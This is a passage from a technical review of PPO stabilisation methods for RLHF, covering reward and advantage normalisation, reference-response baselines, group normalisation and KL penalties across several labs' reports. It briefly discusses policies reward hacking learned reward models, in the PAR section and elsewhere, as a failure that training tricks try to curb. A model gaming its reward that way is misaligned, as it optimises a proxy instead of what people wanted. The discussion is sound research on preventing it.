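Strictly clipping advantages had much the same effect as clipping rewards and kept training stable over a fixed period. But it was harder to tune, and the results were more sensitive to the threshold. Because the group expected operations on rewards and advantages to have similar effects, it recommended constraining the rewards.

This preference makes sense because an extreme advantage may come from an exploited reward model or from a critic that has not yet learned to predict returns for a certain kind of prompt. Clipping the advantage treats both cases alike, while clipping the reward acts before the critic's errors enter the calculation.

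Fudan's combined runs did not show that stabilizers work better together. Operations on the advantages conflicted with clipping the critic's loss, which limits how much the critic's predictions can change in one update. Zheng and colleagues name two combinations that converged. One used reward scaling with the critic clip, and the other normalised and clipped both rewards and advantages without the critic clip. They generally advised against mixing these methods.

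The group did not isolate the cause of the conflict. Possibly, the critic clip leaves prediction errors in place for longer and advantage normalization enlarges them. When the rewards in a minibatch are nearly identical and most of the variation in the advantages comes from the critic's errors, normalization scales that variation to a standard deviation of 1, just as it would for real differences in quality.

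PPO-max normalises and clips rewards and clips the critic's loss, but does not normalise or clip advantages. This avoids the conflict between advantages and critic, although the combination is not one of the two that the group singled out as converging. Zheng and colleagues ran PPO-max for 10,000 steps and found it stable throughout. The run also used a KL penalty, a pretrained critic and other measures, so its stability is not evidence for reward clipping in particular.

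The paper does not give PPO-max's value of $\delta$ and refers readers to the released code for detailed settings. The *MOSS-RLHF* README names the Chinese and English training scripts but lists no thresholds either. Anyone reproducing the recipe should take the value from the scripts rather than assume it is the 0.3 from the ablation, because 0.3 would contradict the advice to clip loosely.

### Four scores from two tasks

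Clipping can also remove differences that the policy needs to learn from. Suppose a batch contains two responses to a writing prompt, with scores of 3 and 4, and two responses to a maths prompt, with scores of −2 and −1. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is about 2.55, so the normalised scores are 0.78 and 1.18 for writing and −1.18 and −0.78 for maths.

Most of the variation in these scores comes from the difference between the tasks. The reward model may simply give higher scores to writing, since its training never fixed a common zero point across prompts.

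At the start of training, a critic might predict 0 for everything. If we treat each response as a single step and ignore the KL penalty, the advantages would then equal the normalised scores. PPO would make both writing responses more likely, including the worse one, and both maths responses less likely, including the better one.

A trained critic fixes this, because it can see the prompt. It learns that writing responses average 0.98 and maths responses −0.98. Once the loop subtracts these predictions, the better response to each prompt has an advantage of 0.20 and the worse one has −0.20. A clip changes what the critic has to work with:

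| Treatment | Writing, score 3 | Writing, score 4 | Maths, score −2 | Maths, score −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised reward | 0.78 | 1.18 | −1.18 | −0.78 |
| Advantage with a trained critic | −0.20 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| Reward clipped at ±1 | 0.78 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.78 |
| Advantage with a trained critic | −0.11 | 0.11 | −0.11 | 0.11 |
| Reward clipped at ±0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
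| Advantage with a trained critic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Clipping at a threshold of 0.3 keeps only the signs of the rewards. Both writing responses receive 0.3 and both maths responses −0.3, which removes the difference within each task. Once the critic learns to predict these values exactly, the policy learns nothing from the batch. Although the critic can correct the false difference between tasks, it cannot restore the differences within them.

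A real batch of 128 would keep more of the signal because some responses would score close to the average, but the policy would learn mainly from the prompts that produced those responses. If even excellent answers to a type of maths question scored well below the batch average, they would be clipped to the same lower limit as poor ones, and the policy would not learn to favour them. A tightly clipped run may therefore be stable partly because the policy learns less, which would also fit the smaller changes that Zheng and colleagues saw at low thresholds.

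Calculating the mean from past rewards can add to the problem. If rewards rise by one standard deviation during training and this mean has not caught up, normalised scores will centre on 1 instead of 0. With a threshold of 0.3 and a normal distribution, about three-quarters of responses would then be clipped to the upper limit. The run would look stable, but an operator can detect this by logging the raw rewards and the share of responses clipped.

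### Alibaba's and Baichuan's choices

Bai and colleagues at Alibaba normalised rewards using a running mean. They do not say whether they also divided by the standard deviation, and they report no comparison with unnormalised rewards. If they only subtracted the mean, the four scores above would become 2, 3, −3 and −2, with the same spread and the same gap between tasks.

Subtracting a constant from the rewards helps mainly at the start of training. If all scores lie around 10 and the critic starts by predicting 0, every response gets a positive advantage, and PPO reinforces whatever the policy writes. Once the critic has learned to predict 10, the subtraction makes almost no difference. Alibaba also trained the critic before the policy, which addresses the same problem, so subtracting the running mean may not have contributed much.

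Yang and colleagues at Baichuan don't report normalising rewards or advantages. They may have done neither, or their training software may have normalised advantages by default and they didn't think it worth listing. Neither company reports needing Fudan's reward clipping to finish a run.

### Evidence that normalising advantages matters

A study from April 2024 seems to contradict Fudan's advice to leave advantages unchanged. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University, compared PPO with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without sampling new responses. To make the comparison fair, they first looked for the PPO settings that mattered most, and named advantage normalization and large batches among the top three.

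They started from a PPO run with batches of 64 and added one change at a time. For dialogue, they trained Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's public comparisons and scored the results with a reward model that played no part in training. For programming, they trained the 34B version of Code Llama on APPS, a collection of problems at three levels of difficulty. The programming columns show the share of problems that at least one of five attempts solved:

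| Training | Dialogue score | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.532 | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| PPO, batch of 64 | 0.706 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| + advantage normalization | 0.716 | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| + large batch | 0.716 | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% |

In programming, basic PPO had cut the model's success on introductory problems by more than half. Advantage normalization brought it back almost to its starting level, and the large batch then raised it above that level. Results on a second programming set, CodeContest, were similar when the model had 1,000 attempts. Success rose from 7.7% to 15.4% with normalization and to 19.6% with the large batch. With ten attempts, however, the large batch lowered success from 6.8% to 5.1%.

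In dialogue, the same changes hardly mattered. PPO without normalization had already raised the score by 0.174. Normalization added 0.010, and the large batch added nothing. The dialogue result is the only one that resembles Fudan's experiments, and it is compatible with Fudan's view that advantage normalization is optional.

Xu and colleagues added the changes cumulatively and never tried the large batch without normalization, so the large batch alone might have been enough to fix the programming runs. They also reported final scores, whereas Zheng and colleagues compared training curves, so a setting that only delayed a collapse could look good in one study and bad in the other.

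Their default settings were closer to Fudan's advice than the headline suggests. They used a KL penalty and clipped reward scores at 20, a very loose limit. On programming tasks the clip could never take effect, because a program earned 10 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise.

### Why programming depends more on the batch

That all-or-nothing reward probably explains much of the difference between the two tasks. In dialogue, the reward model scores each response separately, so even a small batch contains many different values to learn from, but a programming batch may contain no successes. If 1% of attempts pass, the chance that a batch has no passing program is 53% with 64 attempts and 0.6% with 512, the default batch size in the Tsinghua-led study.

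Without normalization, the size of the update would also depend heavily on how many programs in the batch happen to pass. One batch may have five passing programs, each with a reward of 10, and the next may have none. Normalization evens out the size of these updates, but it adds no information when every program in a batch fails. Any variation in the advantages then comes from the critic's predictions and the KL penalty, and normalization may enlarge that noise. This is a good reason to combine normalization with a large batch, as the Tsinghua-led team did.

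Batch size alone cannot explain the disagreement with Fudan. Zheng and colleagues sampled 128 responses at a time, while the Tsinghua-led baseline for dialogue sampled 64. If small batches generally made advantage normalization essential, the effect should have appeared in the Tsinghua-led run.

The programming runs also used a model nearly five times as large, allowed responses of up to 1,024 tokens instead of 256, and lasted 16 epochs instead of five. Any of these differences could have made basic PPO less stable. The learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵ was 20 times Fudan's, but it is a less likely cause because the team lists the same rate for both tasks and only programming got worse.

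### Normalization without a critic

By 2025, much of the research on reinforcement learning for language models had moved to mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers, often without a critic. Without a critic, there is little difference between normalising rewards and normalising advantages. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and uses this normalised reward as the advantage.

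Developers disagreed about which responses to use when calculating the mean and standard deviation. GRPO uses the group of responses to one prompt. REINFORCE++, another method without a critic, uses the whole batch because its developers feared that comparing responses to a single prompt would encourage reward hacking when the responses were too alike. Dr. GRPO, a revision of GRPO, does not divide by the standard deviation.

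In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), an Alibaba-led team, compared these options in one training framework. They trained 4B and 8B Qwen3 models on mathematics problems, sampling eight responses to each of 128 prompts and using PPO's clipped loss without a critic. They describe advantage normalization as well established and cite the Fudan paper for it, although in that paper Zheng and colleagues recommended adjusting the rewards instead.

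Liu and colleagues found that dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards destabilised training on easy problems. The model soon answered almost all of these correctly, so the rewards became nearly identical and their standard deviation became very small. Dividing by it made some advantages huge. When the team subtracted the mean but did not divide by the standard deviation, training was more stable and accuracy improved. On hard problems the rewards stayed spread out, and the division made little difference.

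Normalisation can make a mistake on an easy problem count about ten times as much as a wrong answer in a balanced batch. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If half the answers in a batch are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5 and a wrong answer has a normalised advantage of −1. If 99% are correct, the standard deviation is about 0.1 and a wrong answer has a normalised advantage of about −10.

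The team also tried subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the whole batch's standard deviation, which worked better than using the group for both. In the four-score example, the group means are 3.5 for writing and −1.5 for maths. Subtracting them leaves ±0.5, and dividing by the batch standard deviation of 2.55 gives ±0.20, the same advantages a trained critic produced. Dividing by each group's own standard deviation would give ±1.

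The choice between group and batch standard deviation could matter more with a learned reward model than with checkable answers. If two responses to a prompt score 3.50 and 3.51, their standard deviation is only 0.005, so group normalization gives them advantages of −1 and 1, as if one were clearly better. But a difference of 0.01 may well be noise, since Baichuan's reward model did little better than guessing when annotators were unsure. Dividing by a batch standard deviation of 2.55 instead would give advantages of about ±0.002. Liu and colleagues did not test this case because their rewards came from checking the answers.

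Their results also provide less evidence about chat models than about base models, which have not had instruction training. The aligned Qwen3 models started at much higher accuracy and gained only about two percentage points from further training, which left little room to tell the methods apart. The comparison of group and batch deviations used only base models. PPO on a chat model starts from an SFT model, so Fudan's dialogue experiments are the closer match, though they are older.

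### Task, batch size or reward type

The type of reward best explains the disagreement, though batch size also contributes when successes are rare. Fudan's reward model and the one in the Tsinghua-led dialogue run both gave graded scores, and advantage normalization added little in the dialogue run. The large gains came when the reward depended only on whether a program passed or failed.

The programming results don't show whether the task or the type of reward made the difference, because both changed together. In the mathematics experiments, the reward type and batch size were fixed, but the effect of dividing by the deviation still depended on whether the data were easy or hard. The effect seems to depend on how widely the rewards in a batch vary, and how much that spread changes from one batch to the next. The spread of pass-or-fail rewards is prone to large changes, because a batch can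 be almost all failures early in training and almost all successes later.

Graded scores can also become concentrated, for example when a collapsed policy gives every prompt the same kind of response. PPO-max is partly protected because it normalizes rewards with a standard deviation computed from past rewards, which cannot shrink to almost nothing in one batch. Minibatch normalization of advantages lacks that protection. A direct test would run PPO on the same dialogue prompts with graded scores and with those scores reduced to pass or fail, each with and without advantage normalization. None of these three studies ran such a test.

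For a chat model with a learned reward model, the evidence favours normalising rewards with a slowly changing standard deviation and clipping only the extreme ones. The critic then still has to learn the reward offset between prompts. Liu and colleagues could remove this offset without a critic because they had eight responses to every prompt. Hou and colleagues at Zhipu kept the critic and removed much of the offset using one stored response per prompt.

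## Scoring each response against a reference response

Zhipu used stored responses to address a problem that begins in reward-model training. Hou and colleagues trained one policy on many tasks, including creative writing, mathematics and role-playing, and found that the reward model's scores differed greatly between tasks, and also between prompts within a task. They attribute this partly to the style and length of the responses, and partly to how sharply the reward model separates good responses from bad ones on each task. A high score therefore does not identify a good response unless one also considers the prompt.

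The pairwise loss permits these differences because adding any amount $c(x)$ to every score for a prompt $x$ leaves it unchanged. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023), which Hou and colleagues cite as a similar idea, points out that such an addition does affect PPO. The policy is therefore trained partly on an offset that the annotators' choices never determined.

### Subtracting a stored score

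Before PPO begins, Zhipu generates one response $y_{\text{ref}}$ to each training prompt. During training, the loop subtracts the score of this reference response from the score of the new one, and then deducts the KL penalty:

$$r_{\text{total}}(x,y) = \big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big) - \eta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y|x),\,\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y|x)\big)$$

Both scores include the offset $c(x)$, so subtracting the reference score cancels it. In the earlier four-score example, suppose the stored writing response scores 3.5 and the stored maths response −1.5. Subtracting these turns the writing scores of 3 and 4 into −0.5 and 0.5, and the maths scores of −2 and −1 into the same two values. Even if the critic predicts 0 for everything, the better response to each prompt now gets a positive advantage and the worse one a negative advantage, which batch normalization alone did not achieve.

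At the start of training the policy is almost identical to the SFT model, so new responses and references come from nearly the same distribution. Individual scores differ, but the differences average about zero, as does the KL penalty. Hou and colleagues say this near-zero start helps stabilise training without other normalisation tricks, and they normalised neither rewards nor advantages.

Unlike normalization, subtracting the reference's score does not control the scale of the rewards. But the pairwise loss already gives the scale some meaning. If a response scores 1 point above the reference, the predicted probability that an annotator would prefer it is $\sigma(1)$, or 73%. That may be why Zhipu did not need to divide by a standard deviation. The spread of rewards still differs between tasks. If good and bad writing differ by 2 points and good and bad maths by only 0.1, writing will dominate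 the updates.

### The price of a single reference

The reference response is itself a random sample, so its score adds noise to the reward. If the stored writing response had happened to score 4.5, the two new responses would have received −1.5 and −0.5, and PPO with an untrained critic would have made both less likely. This noise does not push the policy in a consistent wrong direction, because the reference is fixed before the policy samples its response.

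How much noise depends on two variances. In the four-score example, scores vary around the average for their prompt with a variance of 0.25, while the prompt averages vary with a variance of 6.25. Without any baseline for each prompt, the rewards have a variance of 6.5. Subtracting the average of $k$ randomly drawn references leaves

$$0.25\,\Big(1 + \frac{1}{k}\Big)$$

which is 0.50 for one reference, 0.33 for three and 0.30 for five. Most of the benefit comes from the first reference when prompts differ as much as this.

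A trained critic would remove most of the variance of 6.25 on its own. With a perfect critic and no reference, the variance would be 0.25, and adding one random reference would double it. The reference should therefore help most early in training, or on prompts whose typical score the critic can't predict.

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, tested the number of references directly. The team came mainly from Fudan and ByteDance, and published a nearly identical device in March 2024, a month before Zhipu's report. It subtracts the mean score of $k$ stored SFT responses. The researchers trained Llama 7B models and compared them with ordinary PPO, using GPT-4 as the judge and bringing in three human annotators when GPT-4 was inconsistent or called a tie. The table shows wins minus losses, in percentage points:

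| References per prompt | Harmless dialogue | Helpful dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.7 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 11.7 | 14.7 | 15.0 |
| 5 | 17.7 | 18.5 | 28.0 |

For helpful dialogue and summaries, using one reference gave almost no advantage over ordinary PPO. Shen and colleagues attribute this to sampling noise. Each column uses only about 100 prompts, so the standard errors are 8 or 9 points, and the percentages behind the 28.0 add up to 103. On the dialogue data, a separate reward model showed a similar but weaker pattern, scoring the new method above PPO 49.2% of the time with one reference and 54.4% with five.

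These runs tested subtraction combined with rescaling. Subtraction makes rewards smaller, which acts much like a lower learning rate, so Shen and colleagues multiplied the new rewards by the ratio of the average original reward to the average new one. That ratio can be very large early in training, when the new average is close to zero.

They also argue that the method reduces the influence of prompts on which the reward model is unreliable. In their simplified analysis, a response scores 0 or 1, $c_0$ is the chance that a bad response scores 1, and $c_1$ is the chance that a good one scores 0. The expected reward is then multiplied by $1 - c_0 - c_1$. But the gap between the expected scores of a good and a bad response shrinks by the same factor without a reference, so this is a weak argument for subtracting a reference score.

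Zhipu could probably have used more reference responses for each prompt with little extra computation. The team had already sampled and scored $K$ responses to each prompt when filtering the prompts, and the average of those scores would have been a steadier baseline than a single score. Hou and colleagues do not discuss this option.

The references also become outdated as the policy improves. Suppose training raises writing scores by 2 points and maths scores by 0.5. Measured against the old references, the writing responses now score 1.5 and 2.5, and the maths responses 0 and 1. The critic again has to learn an offset between the tasks, though it is now 1.5 points instead of the original 5. Such uneven progress is realistic, since Zhipu's annotators saw much larger gains in creative writing than in maths. As a remedy, Shen and colleagues suggest drawing new references from the improved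 policy and starting a second round of PPO, but they did not test this.

### The 32B ablation and its puzzling sentence

In a 32B ablation, Hou and colleagues plotted reward and estimated KL for two runs with the same settings, one with the reference reward and one without. Reward rose similarly in both, but it started near zero in the run with the reference reward. The team says this steadied training and that the effect was also visible in the loss.

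One would expect similar reward gains, because the reference score is constant for a given prompt and subtracting it does not change which policy is best. The subtraction can affect only how noisily PPO approaches that policy.

The KL result is harder to interpret. According to the text, estimated KL rose much less, "as expected", in the run *without* the reference, meaning that run drifted less from the SFT model. This seems inconsistent with the rest of the paper, which presents the reference reward as a stabilizer. The labels may have been swapped in that sentence, or the sentence may be correct and the explanation incomplete. The reference gave the same reward gain with less drift if the labels are swapped, and with more drift if they are not. The wording alone can't settle this, so anyone citing the result should check it against the plotted curves and any later revision.

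If the settings really were the same, the run without the reference did not normalize rewards or advantages either. The ablation would then compare using a reference with making no baseline adjustment at all, so it would not show whether a reference works better than normalization. The run with neither still gained reward at a similar rate, which suggests that the reference was not essential to finishing a run. Hou and colleagues report no human ratings for that model, so we don't know whether its answers were any worse.

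### Cleaning the scores and prompts before PPO

Zhipu also tried to reduce these problems before PPO began. While training the reward model, the team saw the distribution of scores swing widely, and added a term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{REG}} = r(x,y_w)^2 + r(x,y_l)^2$$

This penalises large scores of either sign. A little algebra separates its two effects:

$$r_w^2 + r_l^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(r_w + r_l)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(r_w - r_l)^2$$

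The first part pulls the midpoint of the two scores towards zero, which the pairwise loss does not do. Scores of 3 and 4 incur a penalty of 25, while −0.5 and 0.5 incur only 0.5 and fit the comparison equally well. The second part shrinks the gap between the scores, which is the information PPO needs. The term's weight therefore matters, but Hou and colleagues do not report it. At a weight of 1, the best gap for a pair on which all annotators agree would be about 0.4, so the reward model would never be more than 60% confident. At a weight of 0.005, the gap could reach about 3.9, or 98% confidence.

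In principle, this term has part of the same effect as the reference reward, since it also moves the scores for each prompt towards zero. Zhipu still found large differences between tasks, so the term was not enough by itself.

A second measure dealt with the reward model's bias towards long responses, which Hou and colleagues trace partly to the annotators' preferences. The team sorted the comparison pairs into buckets by the difference in length between the two responses. Within each bucket, they balanced the number of pairs won by the longer response and by the shorter one.

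Suppose one bucket holds pairs that differ by 50 to 100 tokens, and the longer response won 700 times and lost 300 times. Keeping 300 pairs of each kind would make length useless for predicting the winner in that bucket. Balancing the dataset only as a whole would be weaker, because longer responses might still win most of the pairs with a large difference and lose most of those with a small one. Narrower buckets remove more of the bias, as the team points out, but they hold fewer pairs. The method can also remove a real preference when the longer response won because it was more complete.

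Zhipu did not compare PPO with and without length balancing. After PPO, the 32B model's average response grew from about 306 to 380 tokens, while the 6B model's fell from 255 to 237, so any remaining length bias did not consistently make responses longer.

Third, the team sampled $K$ responses to each prompt and dropped the prompt if the variance of their rewards was below a threshold, since PPO learns little from responses that all score almost the same.

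The filter can wrongly drop a hard question that the model answers equally badly every time, although there is plenty to improve, and wrongly keep a prompt because the reward model scores equally good answers erratically. It also reflects the model as it was before training, so a prompt that was informative then may stop being so. Hou and colleagues give neither $K$ nor the threshold, and report no run without the filter.

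A later study, *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), selects prompts by difficulty instead of spread. It identifies reward hacking and a loss of variety in responses as the main obstacles to benefiting more from additional RLHF prompts. Its method favours prompts that are harder for the model to learn and prioritises mathematics and programming early in training.

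### Two responses per query

Alibaba sampled two responses to each query. Bai and colleagues say that this worked better, but they don't say that they compared the two responses with each other. Each response could serve as the reference for the other, which would give a baseline that never goes out of date. The writing responses in the example would then earn −1 and 1.

The Qwen team normalised rewards with a running mean, which suggests that they did not score the two responses against each other. If they had subtracted each response's score from the other's, the two rewards would always have added up to zero, leaving nothing for a running mean to correct. Sampling two responses can help without any such comparison, because the critic sees two outcomes for the same prompt and the policy gets twice as many samples.

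Zhipu and Tsinghua researchers moved to several responses per prompt within the year. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) normalised each score within the group of responses to its prompt, as GRPO does. This removed the need for a stored reference response but reintroduced normalisation. They trained a 9B model using PPO with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 responses per prompt. More responses improved performance on most tasks, with the largest gains between one and four, but performance on AlignBench, a test of Chinese chat ability, fell significantly with 16.

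These results do not isolate the effect of a better baseline. Hou, Du and colleagues increased the batch size in proportion to the number of responses, and they mention the larger batch as one possible reason reward rose faster. The run with one response also cannot have used the same formula, because it would have divided zero by zero.

Using fresh responses also takes more time than using stored ones, since generation already took up most of Zhipu's training time. Developers have nevertheless accepted the extra time. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) reports that recent RLHF systems for language models often use group-based methods such as GRPO instead of training a critic.

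### Bounding the difference

The most direct recent evidence on reference scores with a learned reward model comes from Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. They pass the difference through a sigmoid:

$$r_{\text{RL}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

Preference as Reward (PAR) uses the reward model's estimate of the probability that the new response beats the reference as the reward. This probability starts at about 0.5 and can't exceed 1, so the policy gains less and less from increasing the reward model's raw score.

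They first trained Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, with PPO on a public preference dataset. After one pass through the data, they measured win rates against the SFT model on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic benchmark, with a correction for response length:

| Treatment of the reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| Running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% |
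| Rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

The runs with near-zero figures collapsed completely, under a very weak KL penalty of 0.005. A stronger penalty also reduced reward hacking in the paper's tests. In the last two rows, rescaling by the minimum and maximum came within four points of PAR without using a reference, so much of the protection may have come from limiting the size of the reward. But PAR held up better over a second pass, when the rescaled run's win rate declined.

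In this experiment, one reference worked about as well as ten, unlike in the study by Shen and colleagues. The sigmoid may explain the difference, because it limits how much an unusually good or bad reference can change the reward. Removing the reference and using $\sigma(r)$ gave much worse results, which shows that centring is particularly useful with a sigmoid. The curve's slope is 0.25 at a difference of zero but less than 0.01 at a raw score of 5, where an improvement would barely change the reward. Fu and colleagues did not include plain subtraction, the method Zhipu used, in their comparison.

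They also compared the reward model's estimated probability of beating the reference with the win rate given by an AI judge. The estimate tracked the win rate up to about 0.8 and became less reliable above that. A probability of 0.8 corresponds to a score about 1.4 points above the reference. Beyond that point, Zhipu's reward keeps rising at the same rate as the score increases, while PAR's can rise by at most another 0.2.

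Penalizing large scores during reward-model training gave little protection here. A run whose reward model had a related L2 penalty, with a weight of 0.005, also ended with a win rate of 0%. As with tight clipping, an exploit can still get the highest score when all the scores are smaller.

On a second dataset, PPO without PAR collapsed on Gemma2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, while PAR kept both runs stable. Qwen3-4B-Base was stable either way. PAR had a smaller effect with GRPO, which makes sense because all the responses in a group share a prompt and therefore a reference score. Subtracting that score from each response's reward lowers the group average by the same amount, so the reference cancels out and only the shape of the sigmoid can make a difference. Even with PPO, PAR did little to improve a run's best checkpoint. Its main benefit was keeping the win rate high for longer, which gives an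 operator more time to stop the run.

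## Limiting how far the policy moves from the starting model

Normalising rewards or subtracting a reference score changes the reward for a response but doesn't limit how far the policy can drift from the SFT model to increase that reward. Zheng and colleagues at Fudan concluded that constraining the policy was the key to a working PPO run. They tested a KL penalty, PPO's ratio clip, gradient clipping, an entropy bonus and sampling from a fixed policy.

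### A moving limit and a fixed one

PPO's ratio clip limits how far the policy moves in each round of updates, but not how far it drifts in total. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, a token's probability could rise by 10% in one batch and by another 10% in the next. After 20 such batches, a token that had a probability of 2% under the SFT model would have reached 13%, 6.7 times its original value, even though its ratio stayed within the clip range in every batch.

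The KL penalty is based on the total change from the SFT model. By that point the token's log-ratio to the SFT model is ln 6.7, or 1.9. With a coefficient of 0.05, the policy loses 0.095 of reward each time it writes the token in that context, for as long as the probability stays that high. The policy can still drift a long way if the reward rises enough to offset the penalty.

The names invite confusion, because PPO has a variant called PPO-Penalty that replaces the clip with a KL term of its own:

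$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[\rho_t \hat{A}_t\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot|s_t),\,\pi_\theta(\cdot|s_t)\big)$$

This term measures the distance from $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the policy that generated the batch, so like the clip, it still lets the policy drift slowly. In the four Chinese reports, "KL penalty" means the deduction for moving away from the SFT model.

### What steadied training at Fudan

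All the constraints in the group's main comparison could make a run converge, but only the KL penalty and the entropy bonus kept it stable for long. With a KL coefficient of 0.05, the curves recovered later in training, while runs that relied on clipping rewards or advantages kept drifting.

Zheng and colleagues varied the penalty coefficient and found that a looser penalty consistently gave higher rewards and moved the policy further from the SFT model. The training curves show that the coefficient controls drift, but they do not show which value produces the best answers.

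They also found that PPO could improve responses considerably while the KL stayed close to zero, so a flat KL curve doesn't prove that the model has failed to learn.

Zheng and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work at Anthropic, which they report used a coefficient of 0.001 and found no significant effect. The two findings are compatible, because Anthropic's coefficient was 50 times smaller and may have been too weak to matter. The reward scales may also have differed.

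Changing the ratio clip's limit had little effect, and no value made training as stable as the KL penalty did. This may be partly because the group used a small learning rate. At 5 × 10⁻⁷, with four updates per batch, few tokens may have reached the limit, in which case moving it would change almost nothing.

Gradient clipping also made little visible difference. It shrinks an update when the gradient $g$, taken over all the weights, is longer than a threshold $c$:

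$$g \leftarrow g \cdot \min\Big(1,\ \frac{c}{\lVert g \rVert}\Big)$$

Gradient clipping protects a run from a single batch with an extreme gradient, but it can't stop many ordinary updates from pushing the policy in the same wrong direction. PPO-max keeps clipping on as a default, not because the tests favoured it.

### Why the entropy bonus was harder to use

An entropy bonus rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many tokens. The entropy at one step is

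$$H(\pi_\theta) = -\sum_a \pi_\theta(a|s_t)\log \pi_\theta(a|s_t)$$

and it is highest when every token in the vocabulary is equally likely, which would produce gibberish. An unlimited bonus keeps pulling the policy in that direction, so the group capped it at a threshold. In a setup that otherwise converged normally, changing this threshold by 10% was enough to make runs fail. Even a well-tuned bonus had no obvious advantage over the KL penalty, and Zheng and colleagues recommended the penalty instead.

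The algebra shows why the KL penalty is easier to use. At each step,

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta, \pi^{\text{SFT}}) = H(\pi_\theta) + \sum_a \pi_\theta(a|s_t)\log \pi^{\text{SFT}}(a|s_t)$$

The first term on the right is the entropy bonus. The second lowers the reward when the policy puts probability on tokens to which the SFT model assigns low probability. The penalty therefore encourages variety only among plausible continuations, and it reaches its maximum of zero when the policy matches the SFT model.

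### Sampling from a fixed policy

PPO normally learns from responses that a recent version of the policy wrote. Training on older responses should make its estimates less accurate. The Fudan group tested an extreme case by sampling every response from the reference model for the whole run. This harmed training less than the group expected, with fluctuations appearing only late in the run.

Combining this setup with the KL penalty made training steadier still, and only this combination removed the fluctuations at the start of training. However, the final policy performed worse. Zheng and colleagues hoped to find a way to get this stability without losing performance.

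Fixing the sampling distribution probably causes both effects by changing what the ratio clip does. If $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is always the reference model, the ratio becomes $\pi_\theta / \pi^{\text{SFT}}$, and the clip limits total drift instead of drift per batch. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, PPO would stop reinforcing a token once its probability was 20% above its SFT value. This would make collapse unlikely but leave little room for improvement. The policy would also learn only from the SFT model's responses, not from mistakes it started making during training.

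### What the coefficients cost

The other teams reported no tests of their settings. Yang and colleagues at Baichuan started with a penalty coefficient of 0.2 and let it decay to 0.005. Alibaba used 0.04 for Qwen. Hou and colleagues at Zhipu give the formula for the penalty and justify it by noting that the reward model may be inaccurate, but they do not disclose the coefficient.

To see what these numbers mean, take a response of 300 tokens with a mean log-ratio of 0.01 per token. This is a small change. If the SFT model were split 50–50 between two tokens at every step, a policy with a split of 57–43 would have a mean log-ratio of about 0.01. Over the whole response it adds up to 3 nats, and the deduction is 3 times the coefficient:

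| Coefficient | Where used | Deduction | Break-even preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Baichuan, at the start | 0.6 | 65% |
| 0.05 | Fudan | 0.15 | 54% |
| 0.04 | Qwen | 0.12 | 53% |
| 0.005 | Baichuan, at the end | 0.015 | 50.4% |

The last column assumes that the rewards are raw scores from the pairwise loss, so a response that scores $d$ points higher than another has a predicted probability $\sigma(d)$ of being preferred. With a coefficient of 0.2, a response that diverges from the starting model by 3 nats improves the training objective only if its predicted chance of beating an ordinary SFT response is at least 65%. With a coefficient of 0.005, almost any improvement in reward is enough.

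The total does not show where the policy has changed. A mean of 0.01 could come from tiny shifts at all 300 tokens or from three tokens with a log-ratio of 1 each. *FIPO* (2026), a study of training for mathematical reasoning, cites research finding that reinforcement learning changes a model at only a few critical tokens and that standard metrics such as KL fail to locate them.

The penalty's effective strength depends on the scale of the rewards, so we can't compare the teams' coefficients without knowing that scale. Baichuan's initial 0.2 and Qwen's 0.04 would have the same effect if Baichuan's rewards varied five times as much as Qwen's, but neither company published the spread of its rewards.

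A KL coefficient taken from one report can be too large for the reward scale in another. Suppose a team clips its normalised rewards at ±0.3, as in one of Fudan's experiments, and uses Baichuan's KL coefficient of 0.2. A response with the highest possible score and a drift of 3 nats from the SFT model then gets a total reward of 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3. An SFT response with the lowest possible score and no drift gets the same total, and an average SFT response gets 0. PPO would therefore push the policy back towards the SFT model even though it had found the highest-scoring response available. With a coefficient of 0.05, that response would get 0.15. If the team kept the coefficient at 0.2 but clipped rewards at ±3, a top-scoring response with the same drift would get 2.4.

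Even with a known reward scale, the coefficient alone does not determine how far a policy will travel. The policy that maximises reward minus penalty has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi^{\text{SFT}}(y|x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\eta\big)$$

If the SFT model is equally likely to write two responses and one scores a point more than the other, the ideal policy with $\eta = 0.2$ writes the higher-scoring one $e^5$, or about 148, times as often. With $\eta = 0.05$, the factor is $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. Real runs usually stop long before reaching that policy, so the learning rate and the number of updates also limit the drift. This may explain how Fudan's policy stayed so close to the SFT model with a coefficient of only 0.05.

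### What a decaying penalty permits

Baichuan's coefficient fell 40-fold during training, so the policy could move much further late in the run for the same penalty. A deduction of 0.6 corresponds to 3 nats of drift at the start and 120 nats at the end.

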